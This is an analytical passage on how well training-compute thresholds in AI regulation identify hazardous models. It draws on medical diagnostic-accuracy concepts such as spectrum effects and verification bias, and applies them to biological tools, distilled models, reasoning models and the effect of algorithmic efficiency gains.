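A change in the mix is harder to correct. In a hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, which would give a patient who tests positive a 78% chance of infection. Another report, based on the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%. The doctor used the right prevalence both times, but the first answer was wrong because the accuracy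 figures came from people who were unusually easy to tell apart.

Prevalence and mix often change together, so they are easy to confuse. Newman and Kohn note that iron deficiency is more common in Tanzania than in the United States and probably more severe, so signs such as pallor are likely to detect a larger share of cases in Tanzania. Closer surveillance can instead lower a test's apparent sensitivity. Where many men have blood tests for prostate cancer, doctors find more cancers, presumably including more that are too small to feel, so the apparent sensitivity of a physical examination falls. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in one of every three.

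In AI too, a rise in the prevalence of hazardous models can increase or decrease the share of them that a compute threshold catches. The threshold will probably catch a larger share if prevalence rises because the largest general-purpose models keep improving, and it will catch a smaller share if prevalence rises because small specialised models acquire dangerous abilities.

### An example with 440 models

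In a hypothetical example, a regulator calibrates a compute threshold on 100 general-purpose language models, 20 of which are hazardous. The threshold flags 18 of the hazardous models and leaves 72 of the other 80 unflagged. The regulator then applies the same threshold to a population that also contains 340 models of other classes, and every model receives a perfect reference evaluation.

| Models | Hazardous and flagged | Hazardous and unflagged | Non-hazardous and flagged | Non-hazardous and unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
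|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general | 18 | 2 | 8 | 72 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 340 of other classes | 4 | 16 | 4 | 316 | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| All 440 | 22 | 18 | 12 | 388 | 55% | 97% | 93% |

General models make up half of the hazardous group but only a fifth of the non-hazardous group, so the formulas give:

overall sensitivity = (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 55%

overall specificity = (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 98.75%) = 97%

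The unchanged threshold still flags the same models among the first 100. But the calibration figures would badly mislead a regulator who relied on them for the other 340. With 40 hazardous models among the 440, a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would mean 4 misses and 40 false alarms. The screen actually produces 18 misses and 12 false alarms. The regulator would think that an unflagged model had about a 1% chance of being hazardous, when the true figure is over 4%.

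Newman and Kohn describe a similar real case. An ultrasound scan at 13 weeks of pregnancy can show that a fetus has no visible nasal bone, which is a sign of Down syndrome. In one study this sign was present in 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome, a sensitivity of 69%, but in only 95 of 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities. A doctor who uses the scan to decide whether to offer an invasive test wants to find all of these abnormalities, so the relevant sensitivity is 324 of 628, or 52%.

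### Why overall accuracy rises

Overall accuracy is the share of all models that the threshold puts on the correct side. In the example it rises from 90% to 93% while sensitivity falls by 35 percentage points. It can also be written as a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (prevalence × sensitivity) + [(1 − prevalence) × specificity]

Overall accuracy weights sensitivity by prevalence, which is 20% among the general models and 9% in the whole population. Sensitivity therefore counts for less than half as much in the whole population, and accuracy depends mostly on how often the threshold leaves harmless models unflagged, which is easy when most of them are small. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use overall accuracy because a test that is always negative is 99.9% accurate for a disease that affects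 one person in a thousand.

A rule that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate on the calibration set of 100 general models and 91% accurate on all 440 models. The threshold is more accurate than that rule by 10 percentage points on the calibration set, but by only about 2 on the full population.

Whether the threshold performs worse in the full population than in the calibration set depends on how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm. If they count equally, it performs better, making about 7 errors per 100 models instead of 10. But missing a hazardous model is presumably much worse than some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If a miss counts for more than about two and a half false alarms, the threshold performs worse per model in the full population of 440 than in the calibration set of 100.

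One could reasonably object to treating all misses alike, because the hazardous general models may be more dangerous than the hazardous specialised ones. If each general model could do ten times as much harm as a specialised one, the threshold would cover 84% of the potential harm in the full population, compared with 90% in the calibration set, and the decline would look modest. To rely on this argument, a regulator would need evidence of how much harm each class could do. Overall accuracy does not provide that evidence, because it gives every model equal weight.

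### A separate compute requirement for each class

The example assumes that a threshold can catch 90% of the hazardous models in one class and 20% in the others. A simple picture of how capability grows shows how this could happen. Suppose that within a class, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the dangerous capability:

capability = *s* + *g* × log₁₀(compute / 10^20)

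Here *s* is the class's starting level, meaning its capability at 10^20 FLOP, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase. If a model becomes hazardous when its capability reaches a level *H*, solving for compute gives the class's requirement:

required compute = 10^20 × 10^((*H* − *s*)/*g*)

Take *H* = 80 and *g* = 10, with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Three hypothetical classes that differ only in their starting level then have very different requirements:

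| Class | Starting level | Required compute | Errors the threshold makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | 20 | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| Models specialised in a dangerous subject | 40 | 10^24 FLOP | Misses those between 10^24 and 10^26 |
| Large models with little hazard potential | 0 | 10^28 FLOP | Falsely flags those between 10^26 and 10^28 |

A specialised class might start higher because its training data concentrates on the dangerous subject. Its 20-point advantage equals the gain from two tenfold increases in compute, so its models become hazardous at a hundredth of the threshold. The number of hazardous models the threshold misses depends on how large the models in the class are. If 20 of them have reached 10^24 FLOP but only 4 of those have passed 10^26, the threshold's sensitivity in that class is 20%, the same as for the other classes in the 440-model example.

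No single threshold is right for all three classes. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch every hazardous specialised model, but it would also flag harmless general models between 10^24 and 10^26 and even more of the models with little hazard potential.

The compute requirement can also fall over time. If better data or training methods raised the general models' starting level by 3 points, their requirement would halve to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then begin to miss hazardous models even in the class the regulator used to calibrate it.

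Real models will not follow these lines exactly. Two models with the same compute and general purpose can differ in capability, which is why the 100 general models in the example produced both misses and false alarms. But the argument still holds if the lines are curved. As long as capability rises with compute, each class that becomes hazardous does so at its own level of compute, and there is no reason for those levels to be the same. Finding out how far apart they are requires measured compute figures for each class.

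Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a related source of error. Each person had a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and anyone at 7 or above had the disease. The test measured the trait imperfectly, so most of its mistakes involved people close to the cut-off. With a prevalence of 20%, the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity when the trait values formed a single bell curve, and 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity when they formed two more widely separated groups.

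Compute thresholds probably have this problem too, since a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will look more accurate in a population of very small and very large models than in one where many models are near the threshold. Better measurement would have helped in the simulation, but differences between classes would cause errors even if every developer reported its FLOP exactly.

### Large models with little hazard potential

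Classes with a high compute requirement cause false alarms. A very large video generator, for example, might exceed the compute threshold with hardly any ability to help with a biological weapon. In some classes, extra compute may add almost nothing to the dangerous capability, so *g* is close to zero and the requirement is extremely large. With a starting level of 20 and a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the requirement would be 10^50 FLOP.

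Suppose 40 such models, all flagged and none hazardous, join the original 100 general models. The threshold still catches 18 of the 20 hazardous models, so its sensitivity remains 90%. But it now leaves only 72 of 120 harmless models unflagged, so its specificity falls from 90% to 60%. Its positive predictive value falls from 69% to 27%, and its overall accuracy from 90% to 64%. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the threshold had become much worse at finding hazardous models.

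Kohn and colleagues describe a medical parallel. Emergency doctors measure BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, to find out whether acute heart failure is making a patient breathless. In one study, 72 of the 842 patients without acute heart failure had a chronic heart problem but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their average BNP level was 346 picograms per millilitre, compared with 110 for the other 770, and the test's cut-off was 100. The test's specificity was 76%, but it would have been about 82% without those 72 patients, which implies that the test wrongly flagged most of them. Kohn and colleagues think these patients belonged in the study, since doctors do use the test on such patients.

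By the same reasoning, a regulator estimating specificity should include large, apparently harmless models in the sample if the law will flag them. Exempting these models as a class would remove the false alarms, but someone would first have to evaluate enough of them to show that they are harmless.

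## How much compute different kinds of AI model need

Measuring how much compute each class of model needs to become hazardous would require testing models of many sizes for dangerous capabilities, so most of the available evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks. This evidence suggests that compute is a useful guide to capability among general-purpose language models from the same period, but a much poorer one when the population includes other kinds of model or later generations.

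### The models behind 10^25 and 10^26

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy in October 2023 by requiring developers to tell the government about training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the figure. The EU's 10^25 figure came into force with the AI Act in August 2024.

Heim and Koessler listed the models near each threshold as of July 2024. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, and one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above 10^25, and there may have been a handful of others. The European rule therefore began with very few flagged models, and the American rule probably began with none.

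Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP reflect different views of which models deserved attention. The most advanced models of the time had taken between these two amounts to train. The higher threshold covers only models beyond those, whose capabilities are the hardest to predict, while the lower one also covers the most advanced existing models, which Heim and Koessler thought might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. They thought a regulator should choose 10^25 if it believes systems like GPT-4 already need oversight, and 10^26 if it believes no existing model is a concern even after further improvement. They estimated that the computing for a training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and $7 million at 10^25, so the higher threshold spares more small developers.

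Neither threshold was calibrated in the sense medical researchers use the word. In 2024 some frontier companies were reporting that their models had no dangerous capabilities, and with few or no confirmed hazardous models, nobody could have calculated either threshold's sensitivity. The case for the thresholds rested on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler point out that all three links are imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

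Developers also trained the models of that period in a similar way, spending nearly all of the compute on pretraining. Fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and the most that Heim and Koessler knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. A FLOP count for one of these models therefore mostly measured the compute used for a single process, learning to predict text.

### How well compute predicts capability among general models

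The best evidence for compute thresholds comes from language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, to its training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

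Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They divided the top models' scores into contributions from compute, shared technical progress, the developer's own techniques and everything else. Compute's share was 77% for the best model of the first period and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Scale is therefore the main reason the top models score so well, but compute doesn't necessarily predict 88% of the differences between frontier models.

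Models trained with the same amount of compute differ enough in performance to matter for a threshold. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to reach the same expected score. For example, an efficient model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have about the same expected score as an inefficient one from the same developer and period trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the first falls below both the European and the Californian thresholds and the second exceeds both. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold.

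A regulator might care more about the best model of a given size than the typical one. If no model below the threshold can reach a dangerous level of capability, it does not matter that some are much better than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this upper limit from thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, the paper fitted a curve that 98% of models score below at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve was at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on the science benchmark GPQA.

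They then checked whether the next period's models stayed under the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is good evidence for compute as a screen, because a regulator could use such a curve to estimate how capable an unflagged model is likely to be. The exceptions were mathematics, where the limit kept rising, and, to a lesser extent, instruction following.

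Most of the forecasts covered only a few months, though, because the periods ran from before July 2024 to March 2025 and each test compared one period with the next. The curve is also designed to leave 2% of models above it. Among 1,000 unflagged models, that is 20, and if the dangerous capability is rare, those 20 could include most of the dangerous models that the threshold misses. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training recipe could raise the limit at a given level of compute.

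### Biological models

Executive Order 14110 had a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently did not expect the general threshold to work for these models.

The models in this class are mainly specialised tools, which do one task, such as AlphaFold 2 predicting the shape of a protein, and biological language models such as ESM3, which learn from large collections of sequences and have many uses. According to Heim and Koessler, the specialised tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. For the frontier of 2024, that is roughly 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. Biological language models can be larger. ESM3's developers reported about 10^24 FLOP for its biggest version. The biggest version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which comes to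 about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula for dense language models. Both are below the European threshold.

The small size of these models is little reassurance, because there is little reason to assume that they need as much compute as a chatbot to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that research on scaling laws is scarce for both kinds of biological model, and that data quality matters much more for specialised tools than for general models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* leaves open how closely compute tracks capability or risk in these tools, and warns that reporting rules based on compute may miss the high-risk ones.

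The fullest survey of AI-enabled biological tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe, a research institute, produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team found 1,131 tools (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*): 890 through a literature search, 196 through suggestions from experts and 45 through targeted searches. They fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts. The team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then picked 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. It assessed the potential for misuse, maturity and availability of each of the 57, and calculated a composite score.

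RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) Red, meaning high concern, and 15 (26%) Amber, meaning that they need case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 51% needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the Red tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

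The team selected the 57 tools for being advanced, so the 23% is not an estimate of prevalence. If none of the other 1,074 tools would have received a Red rating, the share among all the tools would be about 1%. A Red rating also differs from a positive reference evaluation because it takes into account how easily people can get a tool. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in greater depth, which implies that the ratings alone do not show what those tools can do.

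Even so, the index identifies several worrying models in a class that a general compute threshold is likely to miss. Zakaria notes that many of these tools need only modest compute and openly available data. In the earlier example of 100 general models, the threshold caught 18 of the 20 hazardous ones. If all 13 Red tools were hazardous and fell below the threshold, adding them to the example would mean that it caught 18 of 33, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 55%.

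One argument for the threshold is that biological tools are hard to use, so an untrained attacker might need help from a capable general-purpose model, which the threshold may well flag. Zakaria similarly argues that the risk changes fundamentally once a general-purpose AI system can plan the work and operate the tools. Safeguards on the general model might then block some of the misuse, but they would do little to stop an expert who can run an open-source tool without help.

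### Distilled models

A distilled model learns from a larger model's outputs and picks up some of the abilities that the larger model gained in training, so it may need much less compute of its own to perform at a given level.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a common capability scale from many benchmarks and uses it to estimate how fast training is becoming more efficient. The estimate excludes distilled models, because compute spent outside a model's own training run distorts the relation between its compute and its capability. Excluding them was sensible for measuring efficiency, but it would be a poor choice for estimating the accuracy of a threshold that also applies to distilled models.

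Mertens and colleagues give some indication of the size of the effect. They list the use of teacher models among the techniques that set developers apart, and estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written, which may account for some of its lead. At 60 times the efficiency, a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the European threshold, would be expected to score like a small developer's model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

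These estimates cover everything a developer does differently, so distillation may explain only part of the gap. They also rest on a multiple-choice test. A small model may learn to answer exam questions as well as its teacher and still do worse on a long practical task, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack. Measuring how much of a dangerous capability students gain from their teachers would require testing both on that capability directly.

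The misses are somewhat less serious because a teacher has to exist before its students do. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators have a chance to learn about a dangerous capability before small models acquire it. That would be enough for a screen meant only to give early warning, but not for one meant to find every hazardous model. If a hazardous teacher were flagged but its nine hazardous students fell below the threshold, the screen would have caught one hazardous model in ten.

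### Models that rely on reinforcement learning or run-time computation

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pretraining to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They suggested that regulators could allow for these improvements with a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. Later that year the first "reasoning" models appeared, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer.

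Data from OpenAI and Anthropic show other models that, like GPT-4o and o3, have similar pretraining loss but very different capability. The Chinese AI publication 机器之心 reproduced the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The loss figures can be compared only within each company.

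| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year on the index's original version, a pace at which a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ, but the gain looks more than "incremental".

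The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Gains in capability scores have not sped up as much as the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, according to an analysis by the evaluator METR that 机器之心 cites. The link between loss and capability, the second in the chain from compute to risk, is therefore less steady than it seemed when regulators chose their thresholds.

A threshold on total compute may account for reinforcement learning better than one on pretraining compute alone. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, so a developer that does enough of it will exceed the threshold. But reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot with relatively little compute. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and another 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Its total is 7.5 × 10^25, still below the threshold. If the reinforcement learning is worth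 a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, the bottom of the range that Heim and Koessler gave for improvements after pretraining, the model will perform like an older one that used 2.5 × 10^26.

Run-time computation is even harder for a training threshold to take into account. A reasoning model can often do better if it spends longer on each problem, but its training total doesn't include that computation. Two users with different budgets can get different levels of capability from the same model. The training compute a model needs to become hazardous therefore depends on how much run-time computation a user is willing to pay for. This cost provides some protection, because fewer attackers can afford a very expensive run than a cheap query, but the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

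Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two separate trends best fitted three measures of capability, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. The data cannot separate how much of the recent progress came from growth in run-time computation, heavier use of reinforcement learning or writing out reasoning, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

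The rules may also change the mix of models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. The concern was about a possible voluntary limit, not a compute threshold, but a legal rule that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive. Hazardous models would then become more common in the class where the threshold is least sensitive.

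### Newer general models that use less compute

The classes described so far are different kinds of model from those of 2023 and 2024. A general-purpose model can also fall below the threshold because its developer has found better ways to train it.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. For comparison, no model that a developer had officially reported in 2024 exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

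The disclosure is important, but it isn't enough to fill in a two-by-two table, because McCandlish named no models and gave no accounting method. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a follow-up message clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. It is still unclear how the figure treats synthetic data and new versions that continue the training of an old one. The total also depends on the number format, because chips commonly perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a month on the same hardware can produce quite different totals.

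The statement also doesn't name the models, which matters even more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement, and guessed that Opus 5.5 was above it too. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, based on the number of chips a company could plausibly have used for three months. Suppose a developer released ten models in a year and six were below the threshold. "Most" would be true whether the four flagged models were the most dangerous of the ten, in which case sensitivity could be excellent, or the least dangerous, in which case it could be zero.

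Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's capability index. Opus 5.5 followed in September and scored 177.4, close to the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, which has a larger pretrained base according to 机器之心. If Opus 5.5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, California's threshold has already missed a model near the top of the field, but if Nesov is right, it hasn't missed this one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's report on the article that accompanied the disclosure, Kaplan judged that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Companies would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the total compute for one model would be a weaker guide to what that model can do.

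Anthropic has an interest in this debate, since it already favours a 10^25 threshold. But McCandlish said that publishing the figures puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and that the lower threshold might affect it more than most other developers. The company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. If that is true, Claude models are an unusual sample, and we can't infer from them that most frontier models from other companies are also below 10^26.

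### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

required compute = original requirement / *r*^*t*

If the compute a model needs falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(*r*) years. For a threefold yearly fall, that is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. In that time, a fixed threshold drifts, relative to the compute needed, by the full gap between the Californian and European thresholds.

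Estimates of *r* vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues put *r* at about four to five in two families of models, though a cruder method gave them a median near ten. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold efficiency gain across the whole industry between their first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

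The newest direct measurement of how fast training efficiency improves is also the lowest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

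| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| *The Closing Window*, lowest | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, industry-wide gains | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, two model families | 4- to 5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| *The Closing Window*, highest | 60-fold | 7 months |

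Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between large and small models, because many innovations help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two such innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. If so, part of the apparent yearly progress came from growing compute budgets, and developers working far below the threshold have gained less than the headline rates suggest, which would slow the drift.

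The drift may be faster among the models that screening misses. These are the most efficient models, and the compute needed by the smallest model that can do a given task may fall faster than the average. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, fell about 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, or about sevenfold a year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, though a few unusual models may account for much of that drop.

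Even at the threefold rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold can therefore keep catching the largest new models while missing more and more of the smaller ones that are as capable as the frontier models of a few years ago.

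Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP would offset about two years of decline in the compute a given capability needs, if that requirement falls threefold a year. Regulators cannot keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 10^22 operations in a year at full speed. If a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over six years a single A100 could train the model within a year.

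## How verification bias distorts accuracy estimates

A regulator that evaluates only flagged models will not notice if hazardous models come to need less compute and more of them fall below the threshold. It will record no misses, because every model it has found to be hazardous was flagged.

Medical researchers have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein discussed it as "work-up bias" in the same paper that warned about narrow ranges of patients. Begg and Greenes called it "verification bias" in 1983 and published a method for correcting it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

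Verification bias arises when a positive screening result makes a patient more likely to get the reference standard, and researchers then calculate accuracy using only the patients who got it. Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of 1,366 children, all of whom had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without this pain, so nearly every child in the study had it, with or without appendicitis, which makes the pain look useless as a sign. Police research has had the same problem. In two of the studies that *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines, only people who had failed the officers' drug evaluation got a toxicology test.

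De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish partial from differential verification. In partial verification, some cases never get a reference test. In differential verification, every case gets one, but some get a different and usually weaker test. The appendix study and the example that follows both involve partial verification.

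### An example with 1,000 models

Suppose a compute threshold flags 100 of 1,000 models. The regulator gives all 100 the reference evaluation and finds that 30 are hazardous. It evaluates none of the 900 unflagged models.

Among the evaluated models, the threshold flagged all 30 hazardous ones and all 70 harmless ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% and its specificity 0%. Both figures are artefacts of evaluating only flagged models. A rule that flagged 100 models at random would get the same two scores, as long as they included at least one hazardous model and one harmless one.

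The regulator knows only the positive predictive value, which is 30%. If all 900 unflagged models are harmless, the threshold flags every hazardous model. If all 900 are hazardous, it flags only 30 of 930, or about 3%. The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 100%, and the true specificity anywhere from 0% to 93%.

Now suppose the regulator evaluates a random sample of 90 unflagged models and finds that 2 are hazardous. At that rate, about 20 of the 900 unflagged models would be hazardous.

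| Models counted | Hazardous and flagged | Hazardous and unflagged | Non-hazardous and flagged | Non-hazardous and unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged models only | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 190 evaluated models | 30 | 2 | 70 | 88 | 94% | 56% |
| All 1,000, scaled up | 30 | 20 | 70 | 880 | 60% | 93% |

Based on the 190 evaluated models alone, the threshold appears to miss very few hazardous models but flag almost half of the harmless ones. The scaled-up figures suggest that it misses two in five hazardous models and seldom flags a harmless one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar hypothetical example with 500 patients, in which correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

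The positive predictive value is 30% in both of the last two rows. The negative predictive value is 98% in both, because a random sample of unflagged models has about the same share of hazardous models as the whole unflagged group.

### Why sensitivity rises and specificity falls

Let *v*₁ be the share of flagged models that get the reference evaluation and *v*₀ the share of unflagged models that do. If chance alone decides which models get it within each group, the figures calculated from evaluated models will be, on average:

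apparent sensitivity = (sensitivity × *v*₁) / [sensitivity × *v*₁ + (1 − sensitivity) × *v*₀]

apparent specificity = (specificity × *v*₀) / [specificity × *v*₀ + (1 − specificity) × *v*₁]

In the example, *v*₁ is 100% and *v*₀ is 10%, so the apparent sensitivity is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 94%. Among hazardous models, the true odds of being flagged are 30 to 20, or 1.5. Evaluating flagged models at ten times the rate of unflagged ones makes the apparent odds ten times higher, or 15. It also makes the apparent odds that a harmless model is unflagged ten times lower.

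The distortion depends only on the ratio of the rates at which a regulator evaluates flagged and unflagged models. Evaluating half of the flagged models and 5% of the unflagged ones would produce the same distortion as evaluating all of the flagged models and 10% of the unflagged ones, with half as many evaluations. If the rates are equal, the bias disappears. Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman (2013) make this point about biopsies in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer*. They add that the bias also disappears if cancer is equally common above and below a test's cut-off, but this is wrong for sensitivity. If 270 of the 900 unflagged models were hazardous, 30% of each group would be hazardous and the true sensitivity would be 10%. Evaluating every flagged model and a random tenth of the others would find about 30 and 27 hazardous models respectively, for an apparent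 sensitivity of 53%.

The diagnostic odds ratio, a common summary measure, does not reveal the bias in this example. It divides the odds of a flag among hazardous models by the odds of a flag among harmless ones. The ratio is about 19 both for all 1,000 models and for the 190 evaluated ones, because the tenfold factor cancels. This may explain why two large reviews cited by Pavlou and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios in studies with and without partial verification differed by factors of only 1.1 and 1.0. These small differences do not show that the bias is harmless, because, as Pavlou and colleagues point out, opposite errors in sensitivity and specificity can leave the ratio almost unchanged.

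### The Begg–Greenes correction

The scaling in the example is the method that Begg and Greenes proposed. It uses the evaluated models in each group to estimate how many hazardous models the whole group contains, and then calculates accuracy as if every model had had the reference evaluation. Let *N*₁ and *N*₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged models, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of evaluated models in each group that are hazardous. Then:

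corrected sensitivity = (*N*₁ × *p*₁) / [(*N*₁ × *p*₁) + (*N*₀ × *p*₀)]

corrected specificity = [*N*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)] / [*N*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) + *N*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)]

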